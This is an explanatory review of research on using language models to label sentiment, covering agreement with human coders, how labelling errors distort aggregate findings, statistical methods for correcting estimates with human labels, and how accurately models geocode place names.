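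The researchers then trained other models on each group's combined labels and tested those models against the experts' labels. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.9% when trained on Gemma's labels, 85.6% on the crowdworkers', 85.7% on the students' and 86.4% on an expert's. Although Gemma's labels were much more consistent, they were not better training data.

In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge the sentiment of about 150,000 sentences and fragments from film reviews. Usually three crowdworkers had rated each text, and the researchers divided the average ratings into negative, neutral and positive. GPT-4o matched 82.6% of the negative labels, 68.0% of the neutral ones and 63.6% of the positive ones, or about 71% overall.

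Only 6% of the mismatches were between positive and negative, and the rest involved "neutral". Some mismatches also depend on the researchers' cutoffs. On a scale from 0 to 1, they counted anything up to 0.4 as negative. The fragment "Shrewd feminist fairy tale" had an average of 0.39, so GPT-4o's "positive" counted as the opposite of the human label.

### Posts written to have one answer

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) reports much higher scores. In its benchmark, ContentBench, models classify 1,000 invented posts about academic research as sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, neutral questions or descriptions of procedure. Haman tested 59 models in September 2025, and the best low-cost ones agreed with the reference labels on roughly 97% to 99% of posts.

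The reference labels came from three other models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each labelled every candidate post, and Haman kept a post only if all three agreed, so the test left out posts that the leading models disagreed on. If all three made the same mistake, a cheaper model that repeated it would be scored as correct. Haman read every post to catch obvious errors, but one person checking existing labels is a weaker safeguard than two people labelling from scratch.

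The unanimity rule only partly explains the high scores. It removed just 18 of 518 candidates in the half of the benchmark that is balanced across the five categories. The posts were probably easy to agree on because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each one to make a single point that a human reader would easily understand. Real posts often make several points, or none very clearly. The 97% to 99% scores are best read as results for clear cases, and scores on an ordinary corpus are likely to be lower.

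### Where the errors gather

On the balanced half of ContentBench, the 59 models identified an average of 52% of the sarcastic posts, compared with 93% to 96% of the posts in the other four categories. Only 12 models recognised the sarcasm in a post that praises a finding as exceptionally robust because it holds "provided participant 12 remains in the sample".

Accuracy varies widely around the average. The other half of ContentBench consists of sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had misread. The ten best low-cost models got at least 96% of them right, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, got 4% right. Good models can now handle sarcasm when the clues are in the text, but an analyst who runs a small model locally for privacy or cost should test it on sarcastic posts first.

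Real sarcasm is often less clear-cut. In one of the Nepali tweets, the writer says that girls have died without justice because of the prime minister, and so offers him the Children's Day greetings instead. Both people labelled the tweet negative, but a fine-tuned Nepali encoder labelled it positive in all three of its training runs, apparently because of the words of greeting. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it labelled the film review "This one aims for the toilet and scores a direct hit" positive.

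**Neutral and mixed.** A labeller with only three labels to choose from may use "neutral" both for sentences that express no feeling, such as "Check-in is at three", and for those that express mixed feelings, such as "Filthy room, lovely staff" (both examples are invented). This might partly explain how ChatGPT-5 labelled the hotel reviews. It marked 45.0% of sentences as covering several aspects or mixed feelings, compared with 12.5% for the experts. The totals don't show whether these were the same sentences it called neutral.

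A separate "mixed" label avoids the problem, as does labelling each aspect. Many benchmarks instead leave out texts with mixed feelings. Piccolo and colleagues, for example, removed 5,237 texts that carried more than one of their four emotions, so their scores don't measure how well the models handle such texts.

When labelling film reviews, GPT-4o sometimes seems to judge something the review mentions instead of the reviewer's opinion of the film. Crowdworkers labelled "Delivers a powerful commentary on how governments lie" positive because it praises the film. GPT-4o labelled it negative, probably because lying governments are bad. It also labelled "The video game is a lot more fun than the film" positive, although the review was of the film.

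Analysts sometimes want to label an event's effect rather than the writer's feeling. Megahed and colleagues asked for the effect on a share price, whereas Baral and colleagues told both people and models to judge the feeling the writer expresses, not the event. The invented headline "Fire destroys rival's main factory" is grim in tone but could be good news for shareholders of the company being analysed, so either a negative or a positive label is defensible. The codebook therefore has to state whether to label the writer's feeling or the event's effect.

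**Other languages.** The best models did well in every language covered here. Writing the instructions in the language of each text instead of Italian changed the average by less than a point for the three best untrained systems that Piccolo and colleagues tested. However, all five languages (English, French, German, Italian and Spanish) have plenty of written material online.

Nepali is a harder test, and the gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B on it was almost nine points. But the Nepali sentences came from only 11 public accounts, and the researchers removed everything in Latin script, so the results may not apply to ordinary people's posts or to posts that mix Nepali with English.

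### Whether human labels are the truth

An accuracy score counts every mismatch with the human label as a model error, even when the human label is wrong or the text and codebook allow both labels.

Messerschmidt and colleagues rechecked 457 film-review texts to which the crowdworkers and GPT-4o had given opposite labels. Two of the researchers preferred GPT-4o's label in 44% of cases. They preferred it in about 71% of cases where GPT-4o's label was positive and the crowd's was negative, but in only 18% where GPT-4o's was negative and the crowd's was positive. The choice of texts may explain much of that difference, because the crowd's positive ratings in this set were all strong, whereas its negative ratings included borderline cases like the fairy tale at 0.39.

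In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean question whether human labels should take precedence over models' labels. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and turned each labelling task into a yes-or-no question. The three researchers and 13 models released between May 2024 and April 2026 labelled every text using the same codebooks. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases with each other, because that would have given them information that the models lacked.

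Models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with each other. In the seven studies with higher human agreement, the researchers' average alpha was 0.61, and the models' agreement with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the researchers' average was 0.28 and the models' range was 0.29 to 0.44. These ranges leave out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did worse.

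The texts that people labelled differently also tended to be the ones where the models disagreed, both with people and with each other. Nakamura, Tan and Yean compared the models' labels with those of one of the three at a time, and checked whether the other two had agreed on each text. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the third person on about 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they didn't. In the remaining studies, the figures were 81% and 65%. Two models picked at random gave different labels about 8% of the time when the three people were unanimous and about 25% of the time when they were split.

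For one task, about whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers wrote a clearer codebook, and they and the models labelled the same texts again. The researchers' alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. The researchers may have improved partly because they remembered the texts and had written the new rules themselves. The models had no such memory, so their improvement is better evidence that the old codebook had caused many of the disagreements. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

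Nakamura, Tan and Yean conclude that much of what looks like model error is ambiguity in the text or the rules. The evidence partly supports this, but a text that divides people may be difficult rather than ambiguous. A sarcastic remark about last night's match may divide three labellers who didn't watch it, even though anyone who did would know what the writer meant. Models and people can also make the same mistake, which would raise agreement between them even though both are wrong.

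The design has limits too:

- **Yes-or-no questions.** The tasks had no middle category and no scale.
- **The researchers as labellers.** They had no training on the tasks, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. That would have set a higher standard for the models. They did compare their labels with the original annotators' in three studies and with specialists' in two, and found no systematic sign that they disagreed more with these people than with each other.
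- **Rebuilt codebooks.** GPT-5.5, which had helped to reconstruct the codebooks, was also one of the 13 models. Instructions that a model helped to write may suit models. A further check with three original codebooks gave similar results.
- **Small samples.** In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes". With 100 texts, changing one label in such a study can move alpha a great deal.

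The study's two tasks closest to sentiment labelling gave opposite results. The three researchers agreed closely on whether a text was an example of negative campaigning, with an alpha of 0.869. On whether a text used emotive rhetoric, their alpha was −0.022, and any two of them agreed on only 53% of texts, about the rate expected from coin tosses. Neither task asked for a positive, neutral or negative label, so these results don't directly show what would happen with such labels.

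The general finding probably carries over to clearly positive or negative texts, where people and good models both rarely choose opposite labels. It is less likely to hold for "neutral". One of the two people who labelled the Nepali tweets marked 45.0% of sentences as neutral, and the other marked 29.5%. They seem to have disagreed about how much feeling a sentence can express and still be neutral. A codebook with borderline examples could bring their labels closer together.

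Ambiguity also can't explain why ChatGPT-5 labelled 25.6% of the hotel sentences neutral, because Gemini-3-flash and Qwen-3 received the same sentences and instructions, and their labels were much closer to the experts'. Individual models can have strong biases, which an analyst who attributed every mismatch to ambiguity would miss.

One practical way to address the dispute is to have someone judge a sample of the texts that the model and the people labelled differently, without knowing which label came from the model. The sample should also include some texts on which they agreed. Correcting only the mismatches can raise the model's score but never lower it, because the reviewer would not see the mistakes that both made.

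## How labelling errors change a study's conclusion

Most studies report aggregate figures, such as the share of posts that are negative or the difference in that share between two groups, rather than individual labels. Labelling errors usually don't cancel out in these figures, even in a large corpus. They shrink the measured difference between two groups if they are equally common in both, and they can create a false difference or reverse a real one if they are more common in one group.

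### Equal errors shrink a difference

Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of truly negative posts that the model labels negative. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of the other posts that it correctly leaves out. "Truly" here means according to the reference answers. If a share $p$ of a group's posts is truly negative, the model finds $p \times Se$ and wrongly adds $(1-p)(1-Sp)$, so the share it labels negative is

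$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp) = (1-Sp) + p\,(Se+Sp-1)$$

When two groups have the same error rates, the term $1-Sp$ is the same in both and disappears on subtraction:

$$q_2 - q_1 = (p_2 - p_1)(Se + Sp - 1)$$

In an invented example, 30% of posts in district A and 40% in district B are truly negative. The model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. It labels 41% of posts negative in A (27% correctly, 14% wrongly) and 48% in B (36% and 12%). Both shares are too high, but the difference between them is 7 points instead of the true 10, because the errors multiply the true difference by $0.90 + 0.80 - 1 = 0.70$.

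A smaller difference is harder to detect. To have the same chance of finding this one, the analyst would need a little over twice as many posts as with perfect labels.

An analyst who knows the error rates can work backwards:

$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.41 - 0.20}{0.70} = 0.30$$

This is sensitive to mistakes in the rates. If the analyst believed the specificity was 0.85, the result for district A would be about 35%.

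### Unequal errors can invent one

Now suppose that 30% of posts are truly negative in both districts, but people in district A often swear affectionately and the model mislabels some of these posts as negative. Its sensitivity is 0.90 in both districts, but its specificity is 0.80 in A and 0.90 in B. It therefore labels 41% of posts negative in A and 34% in B.

This 7-point gap is as large as the one in the previous example, but it comes entirely from labelling errors. Collecting more posts would only make the analyst more confident that the gap is real. The analyst would also be unlikely to notice the problem from the model's accuracy, which is 83% in A and 90% in B.

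The same thing happens with numerical scores, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) shows. Suppose a model scores one group too high by $\delta/2$ on average and an equally large group too low by $\delta/2$. The errors average zero over the whole corpus. But if $Z$ is 1 for the first group and 0 for the other, and $\varepsilon$ is the model's error, a regression on group membership overstates the difference by

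$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Z,\varepsilon)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)} = \frac{\delta/4}{1/4} = \delta$$

On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, scores that are 0.05 too high in one group and 0.05 too low in the other add 0.10 to the difference between the groups.

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which unequal errors reversed a result. GPT-4o labelled 2,300 news headlines by whether they agreed that global warming is a serious concern. The researchers compared headlines with affirming words, such as "expert" or "proven", to headlines without them. Agreement was less common in headlines with these words according to the human labels, but more common according to GPT-4o's.

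Error rates that are the same for both kinds of headline can't reverse a difference between them as long as sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, so GPT-4o's error rates must have differed. It may have treated the affirming words as a sign of agreement. GPT-4o agreed with people better on this kind of labelling, with a kappa of 0.57, than on the other two kinds in the study.

Labelling errors can distort a study's conclusion even when accuracy is high. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

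### Models that err in opposite directions

*Benchmark Illusion* (2026) points out that choosing a model also means choosing a particular pattern of errors, so a study's estimate can depend on which model labelled the data. An audit by Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, shows how large the effect can be. Three small open-weight models labelled tweets in six tasks, with four versions of the prompt. In the hate-speech task, people had labelled 43.0% of 500 tweets hateful. With a plain prompt, the models did this:

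| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets labelled hateful | Estimated share hateful | Part of a true difference that would remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 44.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 40.2% |

The last column is $Se + Sp - 1$, calculated from Kotte's error rates.

Zephyr's estimate matches the human figure exactly, so checking only the overall share would not reveal its labelling errors. The figures match only because the number of hateful tweets Zephyr missed happened to equal the number of harmless tweets it flagged. With the same error rates in a corpus where 10% of tweets are hateful, Zephyr's estimate would be about 28%. Comparing two groups with Zephyr's labels would show less than half of the true difference in their shares of hateful tweets, even if the error rates were the same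 in both groups.

In a task on abortion, people labelled 67.5% of 280 tweets as opposed. Zephyr's estimate was 27.9%, and Mistral's and Qwen's were both 43.9%. Changing the prompt didn't reliably help. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Mistral's estimate to 53.9% but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%. Adding language about safety and fairness lowered Mistral's to 37.1%.

Kotte attributes these patterns to social-desirability bias, a tendency to give the answer that seems most acceptable. A model might avoid calling a tweet hateful because the label is unpleasant, or overuse the label to avoid seeming permissive. This explanation is hard to test because it fits errors in either direction. Kotte acknowledges that the audit can't isolate a cause, because the models differed in their training data and methods. The error rates matter whatever their cause, though larger and newer models may make fewer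 errors.

### How often the conclusion changes

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how labelling errors affect findings. The researchers repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models and at least five prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, or tweets with and without the word "Trump".

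For each hypothesis they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the model's labels. They called a difference statistically significant if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that chance would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time if the groups were really the same. When the two regressions led to different conclusions, they counted the model's as wrong. They distinguish four types of error:

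| Error | What happens | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive (Type I) | Only the model's labels show a significant difference | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Missed effect (Type II) | Only the human labels show a significant difference | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Wrong direction (Type S) | Both are significant, in opposite directions | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Wrong size (Type M) | Both are significant in the same direction, but the sizes differ | Off by 40.5% on average | Off by 77.1% on average |

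The false-positive rate is a share of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference. The rates for missed effects and wrong directions are shares of the hypotheses where human labels did show one. The overall rate of wrong conclusions weights these two groups of hypotheses equally and excludes errors in the size of an effect. It was about 31% for the best models, including GPT-4o, and 50% for Llama 3.2 1B. Randomly assigned labels gave a rate of 53%.

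Larger models improved mainly by missing fewer real effects. Their false-positive rates were hardly better. Llama 3.1 70B had a rate of 25.7%, almost the same as the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. False positives should be rare if labelling errors are equally common in both groups, so these rates suggest that error rates often differ between groups. Errors that are equally common in both groups probably explain some of the missed effects and wrong effect sizes. A model with the error rates in the district example would understate every difference by 30%.

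The 31% can include cases where the estimate barely changed, because a p-value that moves from 0.04 to 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues tested whether the model's estimate differed from the human one, and found a statistically significant difference in only 58% to 66% of the wrong conclusions, depending on the model.

The researchers also removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as free of error. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3, which are older than the models of late 2026, so we can't tell from the results how often today's best models would change a conclusion.

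### What predicted a wrong conclusion

Baumann and colleagues fitted a regression to see which factors went with wrong conclusions. These shares are of the variation that the regression explained:

| Factor | Share of explained variation |
|---|---|
| Whether the analysis found a significant difference | 56.6% |
| The labelling task | 20.8% |
| Distance of the p-value from 0.05 | 10.2% |
| The model's F1 score | 7.7% |
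| Which model it was | 2.5% |
| Whether the prompt included examples | 0.1% |
| Whether the prompt was detailed | 0.01% |

Small interactions between the F1 score and the task or model make up the rest. The regression explained only 15.4% of the variation, so even together these factors are a weak guide to whether a particular study is wrong.

Results near the significance threshold were the least reliable, with error rates close to 70% when the p-value was around 0.05. Error rates also depended heavily on the task. Labels from some models led to wrong conclusions in only about 5% of cases for detecting humour, but in more than 65% for classifying political ideology. One combination of model and prompt led to wrong conclusions half the time despite an F1 score of 93% on the task.

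Prompt wording may still matter despite its tiny shares. A better prompt can raise the F1 score, and the regression counts that improvement as part of the score's share.

Baumann and colleagues also found no link between human agreement on a task and the rate of wrong conclusions. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because they had removed the texts that annotators disagreed on, and only five tasks had a measured agreement below 100%.

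An analyst can also get a wanted result by trying several models and prompts and reporting only one. This adds to any choices available in the analysis itself. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68.3% of cases. Even with only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 69.7% of hypotheses. They therefore recommend choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results, and reporting every combination tried.

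### Whether 100 human labels beat 100,000 from a model

Baumann and colleagues claim that 100 human labels outperform 100,000 model labels, but this applies only to false positives. About 10% of the hypotheses without a true difference came out significant with 100 human labels alone, compared with 30% to 38% with uncorrected model labels or a simple mixture of human and model labels.

Small samples produce few false positives partly because they rarely produce any significant result. For the districts where 30% and 40% of posts are truly negative, a study with 50 perfectly labelled posts from each would find a significant difference only about 18% of the time. With 500 from each, it would find the difference about 92% of the time.

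The false-positive rate isn't enough to rank methods. In the same research, random labels had a false-positive rate of 8.0%, lower than that of 100 human labels, but missed 93.0% of the real effects.

With 100,000 model labels, an analyst would almost certainly detect the true difference between the districts, but would measure it as 7 points instead of 10. The analyst would be just as certain to mistake the false 7-point gap caused by affectionate swearing for a real one. A small human-labelled sample therefore guards well against false discoveries but is likely to miss modest effects.

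The case for using 1,000 human labels alone is stronger. On average, this gave wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases, fewer than any method that used a model. But the datasets held at most about 10,000 texts, and the human sample could make up as much as 70% of a dataset. Human labels for the full dataset defined the right answer, so a large sample of them had a built-in advantage. In a corpus of a million posts, 1,000 labels would cover only 0.1% of the posts.

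### Correcting an estimate with human labels

An analyst who has a few human labels and many model labels can use the human labels to measure the model's errors and remove their effect from the estimate. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including prediction-powered inference. To estimate a share with this method, the analyst averages the model's labels over the whole corpus and adjusts the result by the model's average error in a random human-labelled sample.

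Suppose district A has a very large number of posts, of which the model labels 41% negative. A person labels 300 of them, chosen at random, and gets exactly the expected results:

| | Model: negative | Model: not negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person: negative** | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| **Person: not negative** | 42 | 168 | 210 |
| **Total** | 123 | 177 | 300 |

In the sample, the model labelled 123 posts negative and the person labelled 90, so the model's negative share is 11 percentage points too high. Subtracting 11 points from the 41% for the whole district gives 30%.

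The human labels alone would also give 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about ±5.2 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about ±4.5, because the only thing left to estimate from the sample is the model's average error. That error is zero for most posts, so it varies less than the labels do:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{300}} \approx 0.052 \qquad 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.17 - 0.11^2}{300}} \approx 0.045$$

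Here 0.17 is the share of posts that the model labelled wrongly, and 0.11 is the net error. The analyst would need about 400 human labels to get the same precision without the model, so using it saves labelling 100 posts, which is useful but modest.

The analyst can do better by giving the model's labels less weight. With $N$ posts in the corpus, $n$ in the sample, human labels $Y$ and model labels $\hat{Y}$, the estimate becomes

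$$\hat\theta = \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(Y_j - \lambda\hat{Y}_j\right)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this does not use the model, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the correction above. In district A the best value of $\lambda$ is about 0.61, which narrows the margin to ±3.9 points.

The weight matters more when the model is poor. With the error rates Kotte found for Mistral on hate speech, a full correction based on 300 human labels would have a margin of ±5.8 points, slightly wider than the ±5.6 from the human labels alone. Choosing the best weight would reduce the margin to about ±5.1.

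### Correcting each group separately

Comparing groups requires enough human labels in each. In the example with affectionate swearing, the model overstates the negative share by 11 points in district A and 4 points in district B. If the analyst subtracts the average error of 7.5 points from both, the results are 33.5% and 26.5%, and the false 7-point gap remains. If the analyst instead corrects each district separately, using 300 human labels from each, the expected difference is zero, with a margin of about ±5.7 points. Karjus likewise suggests checking a model separately on each group.

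Design-based supervised learning, the method that Egami and colleagues propose, extends the correction to regressions. It has four steps:

1. Choose documents for human labelling at random, with a known probability for each document that is never zero.
2. Train a statistical model on the human-labelled documents to predict the human label from the language model's label and any other useful information.
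3. Combine the prediction with the human label, where there is one, into a corrected value for every document.
4. Run the planned regression on the corrected values.

The corrected value for document $i$ is

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\left(Y_i - \hat{g}_i\right)$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is the prediction, $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing the document, and $R_i$ is 1 if a person labelled it and 0 otherwise. If the analyst samples one document in 100, and one with a prediction of 0.8 turns out to be negative, its corrected value is $0.8 + 100 \times 0.2 = 20.8$. That makes no sense as a label for one document, but the document also represents 99 others that nobody checked. Over many documents the corrected values average out correctly, even if the predictions are bad, because the analyst controls the sampling. The software divides the documents into parts and predicts each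 part using the others, to avoid judging predictions on the same data that produced them.

Egami and colleagues tested the correction method with 100 expert labels per dataset. In a misinformation task, an older model, Flan-UL2, labelled 77.6% of texts correctly. The share of misinformation estimated from its labels alone was off by 9 percentage points, and the 95% intervals contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time. The corrected estimate was typically off by 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for an estimate from the expert labels alone.

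### Spending human labels where the model is unsure

Gligorić and colleagues developed confidence-driven inference, which chooses the texts for human labelling more selectively. The language model labels each text and estimates the probability that its label is right. As the human labels come in, a second model learns how well this confidence predicts errors, and the method selects more of the texts where an error seems likely. It then weights each human label by the inverse of the text's chance of selection, so that over-representing difficult texts doesn't distort the result. The method also chooses the best value of $\lambda$.

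In the worst of five tests, the estimates made with GPT-4o and 500 human labels were as precise as those from 30% more human labels. In the best, they were as precise as those from over 300% more. A simpler correction, which used random sampling and fixed $\lambda$ at 1, did worse than human labels alone in two of the five tests.

Baumann and colleagues, however, found little difference across their tasks between choosing texts at random and choosing them by the model's confidence. The models' stated confidence often didn't match their accuracy well. The gains from choosing by confidence probably depend on whether a model's confidence is lower on the texts it is more likely to mislabel, so an analyst should check this on a small sample first.

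They also found that both correction methods reduced false positives but missed more real effects than simply mixing human and model labels, by up to 60 percentage points. Much of this is unavoidable, because a margin of error that accounts for labelling errors is wider than one that ignores them. But the wider margin doesn't explain why human labels alone did better on average than the corrected estimates. In theory, a correction with the best $\lambda$ should never do worse than human labels alone, but this is only guaranteed for large samples. With few human labels, the software has to estimate the correction from very little data.

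### Practical limits of correction

In the examples so far, the label was the outcome. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) considers studies where the label is the explanatory variable, such as a study of whether companies that mention a risk in their reports later lose money. If the model misses a company's mention, that company joins the comparison group by mistake, which makes the two groups look more alike. In the paper's application, fixing the missed cases removed all of the bias, while fixing the false positives removed none. People therefore need to check texts the model did not flag as well as those it did.

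According to the *Methodological Guide*, the R package *ipd* corrects for labelling errors when the labels are used as outcomes, and *pspa* also does so when they are used as explanatory variables.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends having experts label 5% to 10% of the corpus for such corrections. A percentage is a poor guide because precision depends mainly on the number of labels. Labelling 5% of 2,000 posts gives only 100 labels, while labelling 5% of a million gives 50,000, far more than most studies need.

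A language model can also give a probability for every possible label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping these probabilities, instead of only the most likely label, can affect how precise the corrected estimate is. A post that is 51% likely to be negative then counts differently from one that is 99% likely to be.

No correction can make an estimate better than the human labels behind it. If the people labelling the sample mark posts by frightened supporters of the vaccine as opposition to it, a successful correction will reproduce their mistake across the whole corpus.

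### When some texts have no true label

All these corrections assume that every text has one right label. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean found that models and people tend to disagree about the same texts. To avoid assuming one right label, they propose calculating the result twice, once with every ambiguous text counted as negative and once with none.

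Of $N$ texts, let $c$ be the number that are clear and labelled negative, and $a$ the number that are ambiguous. The share of negative texts, $\theta$, then lies within these bounds:

$$\frac{c}{N} \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{c+a}{N}$$

If 250 of 1,000 posts are clearly negative and 100 are ambiguous, the share of negative posts is between 25% and 35%. The width of this range always equals the share of ambiguous posts.

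Reading a whole corpus to find the ambiguous texts would take too long, so Nakamura, Tan and Yean have several models label it and use their disagreements to guess which texts are ambiguous. People then review a random sample, and their findings are used to correct the guess in the same way as in design-based supervised learning. Suppose the guess is that 8% of the corpus is ambiguous. In the sample, the models' disagreements give 9%, but the reviewers find 12%. Adding the 3-point difference to the 8% gives a corrected estimate of 11% for the corpus.

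Reviewers should count a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out a reasonable alternative label, because missing ambiguous texts can make the range too narrow, while marking too many only makes it wider than necessary. The basic version of the method assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct, so it doesn't replace a check for ordinary errors.

The bounds widen quickly when an analyst compares groups. Suppose 25% to 35% of posts are negative in one district and 35% to 45% in another, because a tenth of the posts in each are ambiguous. The difference between the districts could then be anything from 0 to 20 points. It reaches those extremes only if every ambiguous post counts as negative in one district and none does in the other. A codebook that settled ambiguous posts the same way in both districts would rule that out. If it counted all of them as negative, or none, the difference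 would be 10 points.

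## How models turn text into coordinates, and how far off they are

Comparing sentiment between districts also depends on putting each post in the right district. If the posts have no coordinates, the analyst must work out their locations from the text. In published tests of language models on this kind of task, average errors range from about 120 metres to several hundred kilometres. The size of the error depends largely on whether the model has to recall a position from training, can look it up, or can work it out from other places whose positions are in the prompt.

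### From a place name to a point

Geocoding a text usually takes three steps. The first is to find the words that refer to places. *RACCOON* (Lin, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) points out that "Washington", for example, can be a person or a place. The second is to choose between places with the same name, such as Newcastle in England and Newcastle in Australia. The third is to give a position, either as coordinates or as an entry in a gazetteer (a place database) such as GeoNames.

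The second step can produce the largest errors, because confusing the two Newcastles puts the answer about 17,000 km off. Models also tend to favour famous places. *GPSBench* (Truong, Lau and Qi, 2026) describes a question about Rye in Australia that a model got wrong because it took the name to mean the English town.

### Measuring the error

Most studies calculate the distance error with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere. For two points with latitudes $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ and longitudes $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$,

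$$d = 2R \arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_2-\varphi_1}{2} + \cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\sin^2\frac{\lambda_2-\lambda_1}{2}}$$

Here $R$ is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km. Treating the Earth as a sphere introduces an error of at most about half a percent.

Suppose the reference point between Winsford and Crewe is 53.14° north, 2.50° west, and a model returns 53.15° north, 2.48° west. The error is about 1.7 km. West longitudes are written as negative numbers, and if the model leaves out the minus sign, its point lands in the North Sea, 332 km from the reference point. Masis and O'Connor found this mistake in every family of models they tested, though less often in the larger models.

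A few errors like this can dominate the mean. If nine answers are 2 km off and the tenth is 332 km off, the mean error is 35 km and the median is 2 km. The median describes a typical answer, and a mean far above it shows that some answers are very far off.

*Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI models on 500 descriptions of where people had collected biological specimens in New Zealand, such as "3 km south of Coromandel". GPT-4o had a median error of 9.1 km but a mean of 476 km. When the prompt also named the region, the median hardly changed, at 8.7 km, but the mean fell to 45 km, probably because the region stopped the model from choosing places with similar names elsewhere in the world. Naming the region also reduced GPT-5's mean error from 333 km to 51 km and its median from 13.3 km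 to 7.8 km. An analyst who knows the region or country should therefore put it in the prompt.

Studies also report the share of answers within a set radius of the reference point. Lin and colleagues use 161 km (100 miles), a common choice in research on place names. By that standard, an answer in Birmingham counts as correct for a place in Crewe. Other studies use 10 km, 1 km or 50 metres, so accuracy percentages are comparable only if the radius is the same.

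### Recalling a position from training

Without tools or other help in the prompt, a model has to produce coordinates from what it learned in training. Masis and O'Connor tested this by giving three open-weight models from 2024 the names and countries of 1,000 places described in Wikipedia articles and asking where each place was. The mean error was between 215 and 333 km, depending on the model and on whether it had to return a point or a box around the place. Because these figures are means, a few answers on the wrong continent could account for much of the error.

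Poor arithmetic is probably not the main reason for location errors, at least in newer models. Truong and colleagues tested 14 models without tools. GPT-5.1's calculations of the distance between two pairs of coordinates were off by only 0.1% on average. But when asked which city lies at a given pair of coordinates, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 23% of the time.

That second test is strict. The reference answer for one point near Porto is Canidelo, a suburb a few kilometres from the centre. Models often named a more prominent city in the right country or region, an answer that might be close enough for a national map.

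Late-2026 models still can't reliably recall positions at street level. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on places in West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. Without tools, no model put more than 13.3% of its answers within 50 metres of the reference point. Each model answered only ten geocoding questions, three times each, so 13.3% is four answers out of 30.

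In a preliminary check in four US cities, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash were off by hundreds of metres to several kilometres on average, and the errors were generally larger in the two Indiana cities than in Chicago and New York. These errors are much smaller than the ones Masis and O'Connor found, but the questions were easier in one respect, because they named a single city. The West Lafayette test area, for example, measures 5.8 by 4.9 km, so a program that always answered with its centre would never be more than 4 km off.

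Extra reasoning can't supply a street address that the model never learned, and it improved accuracy only slightly. When Choudhary and colleagues raised GPT-6 Luna's reasoning effort from low to high, its accuracy across all seven kinds of location question in the benchmark rose from 3.1% to 4.3%.

### Looking the place up

With map tools, GPT-6 Luna placed all the West Lafayette locations within 50 metres of the reference answers. This shows the model can use the tools, but not that the map is right. The tools and the reference answers both used the same copy of OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers edit. If the map had a gym on the wrong street, the model would return the wrong street and still score 100%.

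Choudhary and colleagues also asked questions using nicknames or descriptions, such as where "the Boilermakers" play their home football games. GPT-6 Luna made three mistakes in 108 attempts. Two came from choosing the wrong Starbucks next to a Chipotle, so even with an accurate map, the model still has to choose the right entry.

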